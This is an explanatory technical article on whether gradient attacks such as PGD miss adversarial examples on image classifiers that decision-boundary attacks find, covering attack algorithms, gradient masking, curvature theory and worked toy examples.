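# Do gradient attacks such as PGD miss adversarial examples that decision-boundary attacks find?

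## How PGD and decision-boundary attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model labels it wrongly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each possible category. In an example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a network may label a photograph "tiger cat" and then switch to "bus" after a change that a person would barely notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes security among its reasons for studying such inputs, and adds that a determined attacker exposes rare failures that random testing would almost never reach.

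An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and researchers run attacks on their own models to estimate how robust the models are. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example near the image. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the clean image and follows the gradient to increase the model's error. Decision-boundary attacks instead search along the surface in the space of images where the model's label changes. On some images, a boundary attack succeeds after PGD has failed. One possible explanation is that the error surface curves so strongly near those images that following the gradient takes PGD in the wrong direction. Distinguishing this from other explanations requires a fairly exact understanding of what each attack does.

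### Norms, budgets and the boundary

Researchers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much an image has changed by taking a norm of the perturbation δ, the difference between the changed image and the clean image x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. An image x + δ is an adversarial example if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the model gives it a label other than the correct one, c.

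Three image datasets come up often: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). A common ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a solid grey square.

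Two attacks must also use the same norm to be comparable, because a budget in one norm is a poor guide to the budget in another. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of around 0.5 for these images.

The boundary has a simple description in terms of the scores. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i. The margin is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score:

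m(x) = max over i ≠ c of f_i(x), minus f_c(x)

The margin is positive when the model misclassifies the input and negative when it classifies the input correctly. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero.

### Two ways to pose the search

An attacker can turn the search for adversarial examples into either of two optimisation problems. The first fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging point inside it:

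maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The second problem fixes the outcome and looks for the cheapest way to get there:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with m(x + δ) > 0

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compare maximizing the loss within a ball of fixed radius ε, as PGD does, with finding the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label, as decision-boundary attacks try to do. They treat the first problem, which is easier to solve with gradients, as a proxy for the second. They note that a fixed ε can miss an adversarial example just outside the ball, and that raising the loss does not necessarily change the model's label.

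A correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose that at one point three classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first. The label is right, and the loss is 0.92. At another point the correct class has probability 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.55, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would select the first point and miss the adversarial example at the second. This can happen even when the gradient is accurate and the loss surface is not curved, though how often it happens in practice has to be measured.

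Replacing cross-entropy with the margin removes this particular mismatch, because the largest margin in the ball is positive exactly when the ball contains an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is often compared with PGD, uses a margin-based loss and adds a penalty for distance.

An exact solution to the distance problem would also show whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget ε, since one exists if the smallest successful perturbation is no longer than ε. In practice, nobody can solve the problem exactly for large networks. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that it is non-convex and NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. Every attack is therefore a heuristic, and the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum.

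### Projected gradient descent

PGD is a heuristic for the first problem. It goes like this:

1. Choose a starting point x₀, which is either the clean image or a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the current image through the network, compute the loss, and use backpropagation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under ℓ∞, this means adding α to each pixel whose gradient is positive and subtracting α where it is negative. Under ℓ2, it means moving a distance α along the gradient.
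4. If the step has left the allowed region, project back to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ this is just clipping: any pixel that has moved by more than ε goes back to ε. Under ℓ2 the attack shortens the perturbation to length ε. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

For ℓ∞, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update in one line:

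xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

where Π is the projection and ∇L the gradient with respect to the image. The sign looks crude, since it throws away all information about which pixels matter most. But if the loss were exactly linear, moving every pixel by the full α in its own uphill direction would give the largest rise available to an ℓ∞ step of that size. "Descent" is a leftover from the convention of minimising: PGD descends on the negative of the loss.

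PGD with a single step of size ε from the clean image reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Some ℓ∞ papers call the repeated version iterative FGSM (IFGSM) or the basic iterative method, and use the name PGD only for ℓ2. Apart from the random start, iterative FGSM is nearly identical to ℓ∞ PGD.

Since the loss surface has many local peaks, a single run may climb one that gives no adversarial example. Restarting from other random points reduces this risk, and the attack counts as successful if any run succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starting points have worked well in earlier studies.

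PGD is a first-order attack because it uses only the model's output and first derivatives. At each step it treats the loss as linear, without computing the second derivatives that would describe how the slope changes. Mądry and colleagues conjecture, based on experiments with very many restarts, that no other attack limited to gradients will do much better than PGD.

PGD's user must choose the step size and the loss, among other things, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute some of its failures to these two choices. They find that with a fixed step, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations below the highest attainable value, so a long run does not guarantee a strong attack. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three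 quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, with weights that depend on the model's probabilities. When the model gives the correct class a probability very near 1, all the weights are close to 0, and a computer with finite precision may round the whole gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD no direction to step in. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 before running PGD. This doesn't change which score is largest, so the classifier's decisions stayed the same. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was useless. After rescaling, PGD measured the model's robustness far more accurately.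 Croce and Hein also propose a loss that avoids the problem, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores so that rescaling has no effect.

### Boundary attacks that need only labels

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and moves it toward the original. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the starting image is random noise. The attack draws every pixel at random and tries again if the model returns the original label. For a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong class, the starting image is any picture that the model puts in that class.

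In each iteration, the attack first takes a small step in a random direction along a sphere around the original image, which keeps the distance to the original the same. It then takes a small step straight towards the original. If the model still returns a wrong label, the attack keeps the new point; otherwise, it returns to the previous one. Over many thousands of queries, the image moves along the boundary and closer to the original. The attack needs only the model's final label, not gradients or scores.

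The attack adapts its two step lengths to the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat on the scale of the sideways move, about half of the sideways moves should land on the wrong-label side. When the share falls well below half, the attack shortens the move. It also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often, and the search has converged once the inward step length approaches zero. Adapting to a curved boundary is slow because shorter steps mean more queries.

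HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also uses labels alone but spends them more cleverly. An untargeted run mixes more and more uniform noise into the original until the label changes. Each iteration then has three parts:

1. A binary search between the current misclassified image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary.
2. The attack tries many small random steps u₁, …, u_B of radius r around that point and records φ = +1 for each one that the model gets wrong and −1 for each one that it gets right. The average of φ·u points roughly along the gradient of the margin, since steps in that direction tend to produce errors and steps the other way do not. Subtracting the mean of φ first reduces the noise.
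3. The attack moves along this estimated direction, deeper into the wrong-label region, and halves the step as often as it must to stay there. The next binary search brings the image back to the boundary, closer to the original.

The number of random probes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the iteration count. Here a correctly classified probe is as informative as a misclassified one, whereas discarded proposals give the Boundary Attack very little information.

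"Gradient-free" is a slightly misleading name for this. HopSkipJump has no access to the model's gradients, but it rebuilds a gradient direction from labels, and the estimate has its own weakness for curvature. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²r²d² / (8‖∇m‖²)

where d is the number of pixel values and L bounds how fast the gradient of the margin changes from point to point. The larger L is, the smaller the radius r must be to keep the guarantee. Their convergence proof, which assumes a smooth margin and access to its true gradient, also promises only a stationary point, a place where small moves along the boundary bring no first-order gain. They warn that a targeted run, which starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, may get stuck in a bad local minimum.

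Some later label-only attacks depend on the boundary being flat. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and searches along it from the original image, assuming that the boundary has low curvature near real data. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) argues that where the boundary curves sharply, the wrong-label region can be so narrow that this straight search misses it. Its attack instead searches along a semicircle between the original image and the current boundary point. This path is sure to cross the boundary, but the basic version of the attack still becomes less efficient as curvature increases. Boundary attacks and PGD therefore can't be divided into methods for curved boundaries and methods for flat ones.

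### Boundary attacks that use gradients

The LogBarrier attack of Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, applies a textbook method for constrained optimisation to the distance problem. It too starts from a misclassified image, which it makes by adding random noise of increasing strength to the original. From there it minimises

‖δ‖ − λ · log m(x + δ)

by gradient descent. (For ℓ2 the first term is the squared norm, and for ℓ∞ a smooth approximation to the largest pixel change.) The logarithm is the barrier. As the image approaches the boundary from the wrong-label side, the margin falls towards zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, and the penalty grows without limit. The first term pulls the image towards the original while the second holds it off the boundary.

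After a round of descent steps, the attack multiplies λ by 0.75 and begins another round. The smaller λ weakens the barrier, which lets the image move closer to the boundary. The default for ℓ∞ is 25 rounds of up to 1,000 steps each.

Close to the boundary, the gradient of the barrier is very large, and a step can move the image across into the correctly classified region. The attack then backtracks by repeatedly moving the image halfway back to the previous one until it is misclassified again. This always works because the previous image was misclassified. Finlay and colleagues say they rarely saw the problem and included backtracking as a safety measure.

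The Brendel–Bethge attack, introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), is a version of the Boundary Attack that uses gradients instead of a random walk. In their experiments, it starts from the nearest image in the data that the model labels differently and finds the boundary with at most ten steps of binary search. The gradient of the margin at that point is perpendicular to the boundary, so the attack can treat the boundary as locally flat. It then calculates the step that brings the image closest to the original while staying on this flat approximation, keeping every pixel in its valid range, and not exceeding a set length. The length limit, or trust region, is needed because the approximation is good only nearby, and it is the only setting the user has to choose. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to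 be reliable near the boundary. A confident model's scores can be almost flat around a clean image, but they must be changing at the boundary, where two classes have equal scores.

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, breaks the pattern, because its first run starts at the clean image just as PGD can. For each wrong class l, Croce and Hein approximate the boundary by a flat surface and estimate its distance as

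|f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖

with scores and gradients taken at the current point. (The norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation: ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 for ℓ2.) The attack picks the class with the nearest surface and projects two points onto it, the current image and the original. Its next position is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed a little further so as to cross the boundary. Including the original keeps the search from wandering off. An older attack, DeepFool, takes similar steps without that pull and stops at the first misclassified point, which is often needlessly far away.

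Whenever FAB reaches a misclassified image, it records the distance from the original, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continues. At the end, it briefly searches the line between its best result and the original for a closer misclassified image. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original is half the best distance so far. FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the attack, because the numerator and denominator of the distance formula grow by the same factor.

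### What a success can mean

"Boundary" and "gradient-free" are separate properties.

| Attack | Information from the model | Where the first run starts | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient of a loss | Clean image, or a random point within ε | Loss, within a fixed ε |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Misclassified noise | Distance |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Misclassified noisy copy of the image | Distance |
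| LogBarrier | Gradients of class scores | Misclassified noisy copy of the image | Distance |
| Brendel–Bethge | Gradients of class scores | Another picture with a different label | Distance |
| FAB | Gradients of class scores | Clean image | Distance |

*Starting points are for untargeted attacks.*

The last three are first-order attacks, like PGD. If LogBarrier finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, it does so using gradients, but it differs from PGD in where it starts and what it optimises. A first run of FAB can start at the same point as PGD, in which case the starting point can't explain why FAB succeeded where PGD failed. Comparing PGD with the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump tests the role of gradients most directly, but even these attacks differ from PGD in starting point and objective as well as in the information they use.

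Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist nearby but the model's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading to lead an attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that makes a defence look strong against iterative attacks when it is not. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because part of the defence is not differentiable. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the network or the input. Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next pass.

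PGD can fail in these ways even when the decision boundary is not curved. The CIFAR-10 defence with the oversized scores is the clearest case, because rescaling the scores takes PGD from useless to effective without moving the boundary. Strong loss curvature may well mislead PGD in some models, but a missed example is not evidence of it until simpler causes have been ruled out.

A standard test for gradient masking compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. An attacker with full access to a model can always ignore the gradients, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well as gradient-free ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard better results from gradient-free attacks as strong evidence of masking, and they expect very few individual images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient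 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five commonly checked signs do not cover every case of gradient obfuscation, so a model that shows none of them may still have obfuscated gradients.

### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and comparing attacks image by image

Researchers usually report an attack's results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may perturb each one by up to ε. Any single attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because it may fail to find an adversarial example for an image that has one.

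Each PGD run gives robust accuracy at a single ε. An attack that minimises distance gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, since one can count how many of the distances it finds fall below each ε. A fair comparison between the two uses a fixed ε. PGD is not designed to find the nearest adversarial example in the ball, so its average perturbation will look large beside that of an attack that minimises distance. To get a distance from PGD, one can run it repeatedly on the same image and search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds.

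The choice of attack also affects how people build defences. Adversarial training, the best-known method, trains the model on adversarial examples instead of clean images. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD supplies an approximate answer. The outer problem is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. If PGD misses a certain kind of adversarial example, the model never trains on that kind, and a test with PGD will probably miss it too. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to mask its gradients from that attack and little else.

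Overall success rates can't show whether PGD misses adversarial examples that a boundary attack finds, because the two attacks may succeed on different images. Suppose that a model classifies 1,000 clean images correctly, and that PGD fools it on 500 of them and a boundary attack on 480. If the 480 are all among the 500, the boundary attack has added nothing. If they are all different images, PGD has missed 480 and the model's robust accuracy is at most 2%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

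Finlay and Oberman compared PGD, LogBarrier, the Boundary Attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack by how close their adversarial examples were to the original image. PGD found the closest one for most images, but one of the other three did so for a "significant portion". That portion can include images for which PGD also found an adversarial example within the budget, only slightly farther from the original, so the share that PGD missed outright could be much smaller.

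Even a proper image-by-image count depends on each attack's computing budget and implementation. An iteration of FAB takes three passes through the network and an iteration of PGD takes two, so Croce and Hein gave PGD one and a half times as many iterations. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that ranks gradient-based attacks, reports critical errors in attack libraries that keep some attacks from running properly. And because PGD starts from a random point, a second batch of restarts can find adversarial examples for images that the first batch missed. The natural control for adding a boundary attack is therefore to give PGD the same extra computing time.

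## Theory: how curvature can hide an adversarial example from the gradient

PGD's linear approximation of the loss is usually good over a single short step but can be badly wrong over the whole perturbation budget. An adversarial example can therefore be impossible to predict from the slope at the clean image. Finlay and Oberman give a condition for robustness based on the size of this error.

### A guarantee with an error term

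Their argument uses the margin m instead of cross-entropy, so an adversarial example is any point in the ball where m is positive. The linear approximation at an image x predicts that a perturbation v will change the margin by ⟨v, ∇m(x)⟩, which is each pixel's change times the slope for that pixel, added up. The modulus of continuity, ω(ε), is the largest amount by which the true margin can exceed the prediction within distance ε:

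ω(ε) = max over x and ‖v‖ ≤ ε of m(x + v) − m(x) − ⟨v, ∇m(x)⟩

Only errors in the attacker's favour count. The predicted change itself can't be larger than ε‖∇m(x)‖\*, where the star marks the dual norm, so for every perturbation within the budget

m(x + v) ≤ m(x) + ε‖∇m(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

If the right-hand side is negative, no adversarial example exists. For a correctly classified image m(x) is negative, and −m(x) is the gap that an attacker has to close. The image is therefore safe if

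−m(x) > ε‖∇m(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

A large gap and a small gradient are not enough to guarantee that an image is safe. Suppose that the gap is 1, the gradient has norm 0.1 and the budget is 1. The linear approximation puts the boundary at distance 10, well beyond the budget. If ω(1) is below 0.9, the image is safe. If ω(1) is 2, the margin might rise as high as 1.1, so an adversarial example may exist within the budget despite the small gradient. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the gap, the gradient and ω(1) by ten.

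The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still be robust. It is also pessimistic because it uses the worst error over all images. The same derivation works with the error around a single image, and the examples below use that local version.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling perturbations and fitting a distribution to the largest errors. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate is ω(0.5) = 1.80 in the ℓ2 norm, and the average gradient norm is 3.05. An image with that gradient norm would need a gap of about 3.3 to be safe at distance 0.5, and ω would make up more than half of that gap. For a network they trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the gradient norm is 0.40 and ω(0.5) is 0.02, so ω makes up less than a tenth of the required gap. At distance 0.25, the bound certifies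 69% of test images for the adversarially trained network and none for the undefended one.

These certificates are only as reliable as the sampling used to estimate ω. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a weak gradient penalty, the estimated upper bound on the error rate was 19.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but attacks reached 24.9%. Finlay and Oberman attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimating ω. Random samples can easily miss a narrow region where the margin rises sharply, and such a region is also hard for PGD to find.

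### Why ReLU networks can have a large ω

If the margin is smooth, its second derivatives limit ω. A Taylor expansion gives ω(ε) ≤ ½Cε², where C is the largest second derivative in any direction. (Finlay and Oberman use the looser Cε².)

Most image classifiers are not smooth, because they consist largely of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is linear on either side of z = 0. Together, the units divide the space of images into many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the scores are linear functions of the pixels, so their gradient is constant and their second derivative is zero. The gradient jumps at the border between two regions. Since borders have no volume, the second derivative at a randomly chosen image is zero, regardless of how the network behaves a short distance away.

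The jumps still contribute to ω. If the slope in some direction increases by J at distance s from the image, then at a larger distance ε the margin exceeds the linear prediction by J(ε − s). For example, a jump of 10 at distance 0.8 makes the linear prediction too low by 2 at distance 1.

Such jumps may affect how fast ω grows with ε. Under constant curvature, doubling ε multiplies ω by four, while a jump right beside the image only doubles it. In Finlay and Oberman's estimates, going from ε = 0.5 to ε = 1 multiplied ω by 4 for a network adversarially trained at 2/255 but by only 1.7 for the undefended network. This is weak evidence of jumps, because a smooth function whose slope rises quickly near the image and then levels off would also give a factor close to 2. A factor below 2 means that the slope falls again farther out or that the estimates are off.

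Jumps in the gradient make it harder to maximise a ReLU network's output by gradient ascent. In *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study this problem not for attacks but for networks that stand in for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. They note that on a smooth function, a very small gradient suggests that the search has reached a critical point, and a small random nudge will generally move it off a saddle. In a ReLU network, the critical points lie on the borders between regions, so the size of the gradient doesn't show how close the search is to a local optimum. Their algorithm instead restarts near the best point so far when it stops making progress. For attacks, Finlay and Oberman point out that the loss can rise steeply just outside a region where the gradient is small, in which case PGD will make the network look more robust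 than it is.

### Smooth curvature: a trap that PGD can escape

Two small examples show how differently smooth curvature and a gradient jump affect the search. Take an image with only two pixel values, a and b, and put the clean image at (0, 0). The budget is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so the attacker may go anywhere in the unit disc. Limits on pixel values play no part. Let the margin be

m(a, b) = −1 + 0.1a + 2b²

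The gradient is (0.1, 4b), which equals (0.1, 0) at the centre and everywhere else on the a-axis. Gradient ascent from the centre therefore moves along that axis to (1, 0), where the margin is −0.9. Every further step leaves the disc, and the projection brings it back to (1, 0). The attack fails even though (0, 0.71) is an adversarial example.

If the search starts at (0, 0.01) and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient, every step multiplies b by 1.4, because the slope along b is 4b. After 12 steps b is 0.57 and the margin is still −0.35. After 13 steps b is 0.79 and the margin is 0.27, so the search has crossed the boundary. (Steps with a fixed length of 0.1, which ℓ2 PGD would take, cross it in eight.) Starting much closer to the axis, at b = 0.000001, raises the number of steps from 13 to only 40, because b grows exponentially. The search never crosses only if b starts at exactly 0, and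 a random start has probability zero of landing on that line.

The example belongs to a well-understood class of problems, optimizing a quadratic function over a ball. Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, prove that projected gradient descent reaches the global optimum under mild conditions, even though the problem is not convex. The exception is a "hard case" in which the linear part of the function has no component along the most strongly curved direction. The example is a hard case because its linear part, 0.1a, points along a and all its curvature is along b. Carmon and Duchi handle this case by adding a small random vector to the linear part. For a closely related problem, with a cubic penalty in place of the ball, they also show that the number of steps grows at most logarithmically with the number of dimensions.

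*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) gives a weaker but broader result for smooth functions in general. A strict saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the function curves downward in at least one direction. If every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle, gradient descent from a random start with a small enough step almost surely avoids the saddles and ends in a local minimum, unless the function decreases without limit. A local optimum need not be an adversarial example.

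That theorem covers unconstrained problems, but an attack must stay within its budget and the valid range of pixel values. Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, show that the result can fail with a single linear constraint. In their example, which has two variables and a smooth function, projected gradient descent converges to a strict saddle from every starting point in a small square. The gradient steps repeatedly cross the constraint line, the projection returns the search to the line, and the search moves along it into the saddle. They conjecture that adding random noise wouldn't prevent this. So a smooth loss doesn't guarantee that PGD escapes a saddle, though it makes the conditions for getting stuck more specific.

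### A gradient jump: a trap that restarts rarely avoid

Now replace the smooth curvature with one large ReLU unit:

m(a, b) = −1 + 0.1a + 10·max(0, b − 0.8)

The gradient is (0.1, 0) where b is below 0.8 and (0.1, 10) where b is above 0.8. The adversarial examples lie in a thin cap at the top of the disc, roughly where b exceeds 0.9. PGD started from the centre behaves exactly as before and stops at (1, 0) with a margin of −0.9.

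This time, nudging the starting point to b = 0.01, or even to b = 0.79, doesn't help, because the gradient still has no component along b. A search that starts there moves right until it reaches the edge of the disc, and the projection then slides it round to (1, 0). Only starts with b above 0.8 succeed. That part of the disc has an area of arccos(0.8) − 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.1635, which is 5.2% of the disc's total area, π. The chance that at least one of 20 random starts succeeds is 1 − 0.948²⁰, or about 66%. It takes 57 starts to raise the chance to 95%.

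In two dimensions, an attacker can find the adversarial example with enough random restarts. In higher dimensions restarts almost never succeed, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane b = 0. In 100 dimensions, if the other 98 pixels have no effect on the margin, the share of the unit ball with b above 0.8 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Higher dimensions barely affect the attack on the smooth example. In 100 dimensions a random start typically has |b| of about 0.1, and gradient ascent reaches an adversarial example in about seven steps.

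| | Smooth curvature | Gradient jump |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the centre | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm at the centre | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ω(1) around the centre | 2 | 2 |
| Highest margin in the disc | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| PGD from the centre | Stops at −0.9 | Stops at −0.9 |
| Random starts that succeed, 2 dimensions | Practically all | 5.2% |
| Random starts that succeed, 100 dimensions | Practically all | About 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

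The result for 100 dimensions depends on the shape of the ball. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, a random start is uniform in a box, and any given pixel exceeds 0.8 in 10% of starts, however many other pixels there are. But if the ReLU unit responds to the average of all 100 pixels and switches on at 0.8, only about 10⁻⁵⁸ of starts activate it, so restarts almost never help when the jump depends on many pixels at once.

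As the table shows, ω can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how far the margin can rise above the linear prediction but not whether the gradient changes gradually on the way there. If the change is gradual, a tiny displacement produces a tiny slope, which produces a larger displacement. A distant jump doesn't allow this amplification, because the slope stays the same right up to the border. A search with a random start and enough steps can therefore often escape smooth curvature on its own, but usually not an abrupt change of gradient far from the start.

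Local measurements of curvature can give the wrong warning as well. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on fast adversarial training, derives a condition for the worst ℓ2 perturbation when the loss is locally convex. A simple iteration that repeatedly recomputes the gradient converges if

K = 2ε × (norm of the second derivatives) / (norm of the gradient)

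is below 1. The ratio is a sensible measure, because curvature misleads an attack only in proportion to the gradient and the distance to travel. At the centre of the smooth example K is 2 × 4 / 0.1 = 80, yet PGD escapes easily. With the gradient jump the second derivatives at the centre are zero, so K calculated there is 0, and PGD almost never succeeds. An attack that used second derivatives would have the same difficulty, since at the centre there are none to use.

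The difference between smooth and abrupt changes in slope is a matter of degree. Replacing max(0, z) with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given here by 0.02·log(1 + e^(z/0.02)), makes the margin smooth everywhere while barely changing its values. The slope along b at the centre is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of exactly zero, which is still too small to help PGD in any realistic number of steps. Conversely, a trained network has many ReLU units, and a long series of small jumps in slope acts much like smooth curvature. Whether real networks resemble the easy example or the hard one is an empirical question.

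A boundary attack approaches the cap from outside. Suppose it starts at (0, 3), which the model misclassifies with a margin of 21, and searches along the straight line to the centre. It meets the boundary at (0, 0.9), within the budget. Even if the search instead moves outwards from the centre in a random direction until the label changes, roughly as LogBarrier does by adding noise, it meets this part of the boundary in just under half of all directions. In 100 dimensions the share is the same and the meeting point is usually more than ten times the budget away, but the boundary is flat and the attack can follow it back to distance 0.9.

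PGD would also succeed from (0, 3), because the projection would put it at (0, 1), inside the cap. The boundary attack's advantage here therefore comes from being free to start outside the ball, not from working without gradients.

### When PGD provably reaches a peak

Some theoretical results are much more favorable to PGD. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove that PGD quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a network with one hidden layer of softplus units, a single output and random weights, as at the start of training. Their proof uses squared error, but they argue that the result carries over to other losses, including cross-entropy. If PGD starts at a random point in an ℓ2 ball and its step size η is small enough, then with high probability it comes close to a local maximum on the surface of the ball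 within a number of steps of order 1/η².

The proof rules out each way the search could get stuck. The gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so the search keeps making progress until it reaches the surface. No critical point on the surface is a saddle, so each one is a local maximum or a local minimum. The gradient's direction varies so little over the ball that the search never comes near a local minimum.

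The theorem's assumptions in effect keep ω small compared with the gradient, which excludes both examples above. The number of hidden units must be at least of order d^(5/2), where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 that is about 520 million units, up to an unspecified constant. The budget must be smaller than order 1/(log width)², or about 0.0025 at that width, again up to a constant; the usual ℓ2 budget is around 0.5. The theorem guarantees only a local maximum, but Deng and colleagues show that this maximum is the only one, and so the global one, if the budget is below a second threshold.

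Two related results also guarantee a change of label. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step is enough in such networks, with a perturbation smaller than the input by a factor of about √d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that an FGSM-type step also works in random networks with more layers. But these networks are random too. The theorems explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find before training, but training itself might create a distant jump.

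Deng and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarial training makes the search harder. They started PGD from the worst points, where the loss was lowest, on a multi-layer network for MNIST. PGD escaped these points easily after a few rounds of adversarial training, but with much more difficulty after many rounds. The researchers expect such a slowdown on theoretical grounds, because the gradient shrinks as the network's error approaches zero. That would be a form of gradient masking and wouldn't require curvature. They conclude that PGD is trustworthy in the initial phase of adversarial training, but this doesn't show that it is trustworthy for testing the finished model.

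### When boundary attacks fail in turn

GeoDA is not the only label-only attack that needs the boundary itself to be nearly flat. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) puts qFool, an earlier attack, in the same category. Rahmati and colleagues prove that GeoDA converges to the smallest ℓ2 perturbation if

κr < 1

where r is the length of that perturbation and κ is the boundary's curvature, one divided by its radius of curvature. They assume unlimited queries. With a limited number, more iterations can remove the error due to curvature, but some error from the noisy estimate of the boundary's direction remains.

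Part of the condition holds automatically. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that, at its closest point to the image, the boundary can curve around the image only if its radius of curvature is larger than its distance from the image. If it curved more tightly, another part of the boundary would be closer. The condition is not automatic for the rest of the boundary, or for boundaries that curve the opposite way and enclose the wrong-label region in a narrow spike of the kind CGBA was designed for.

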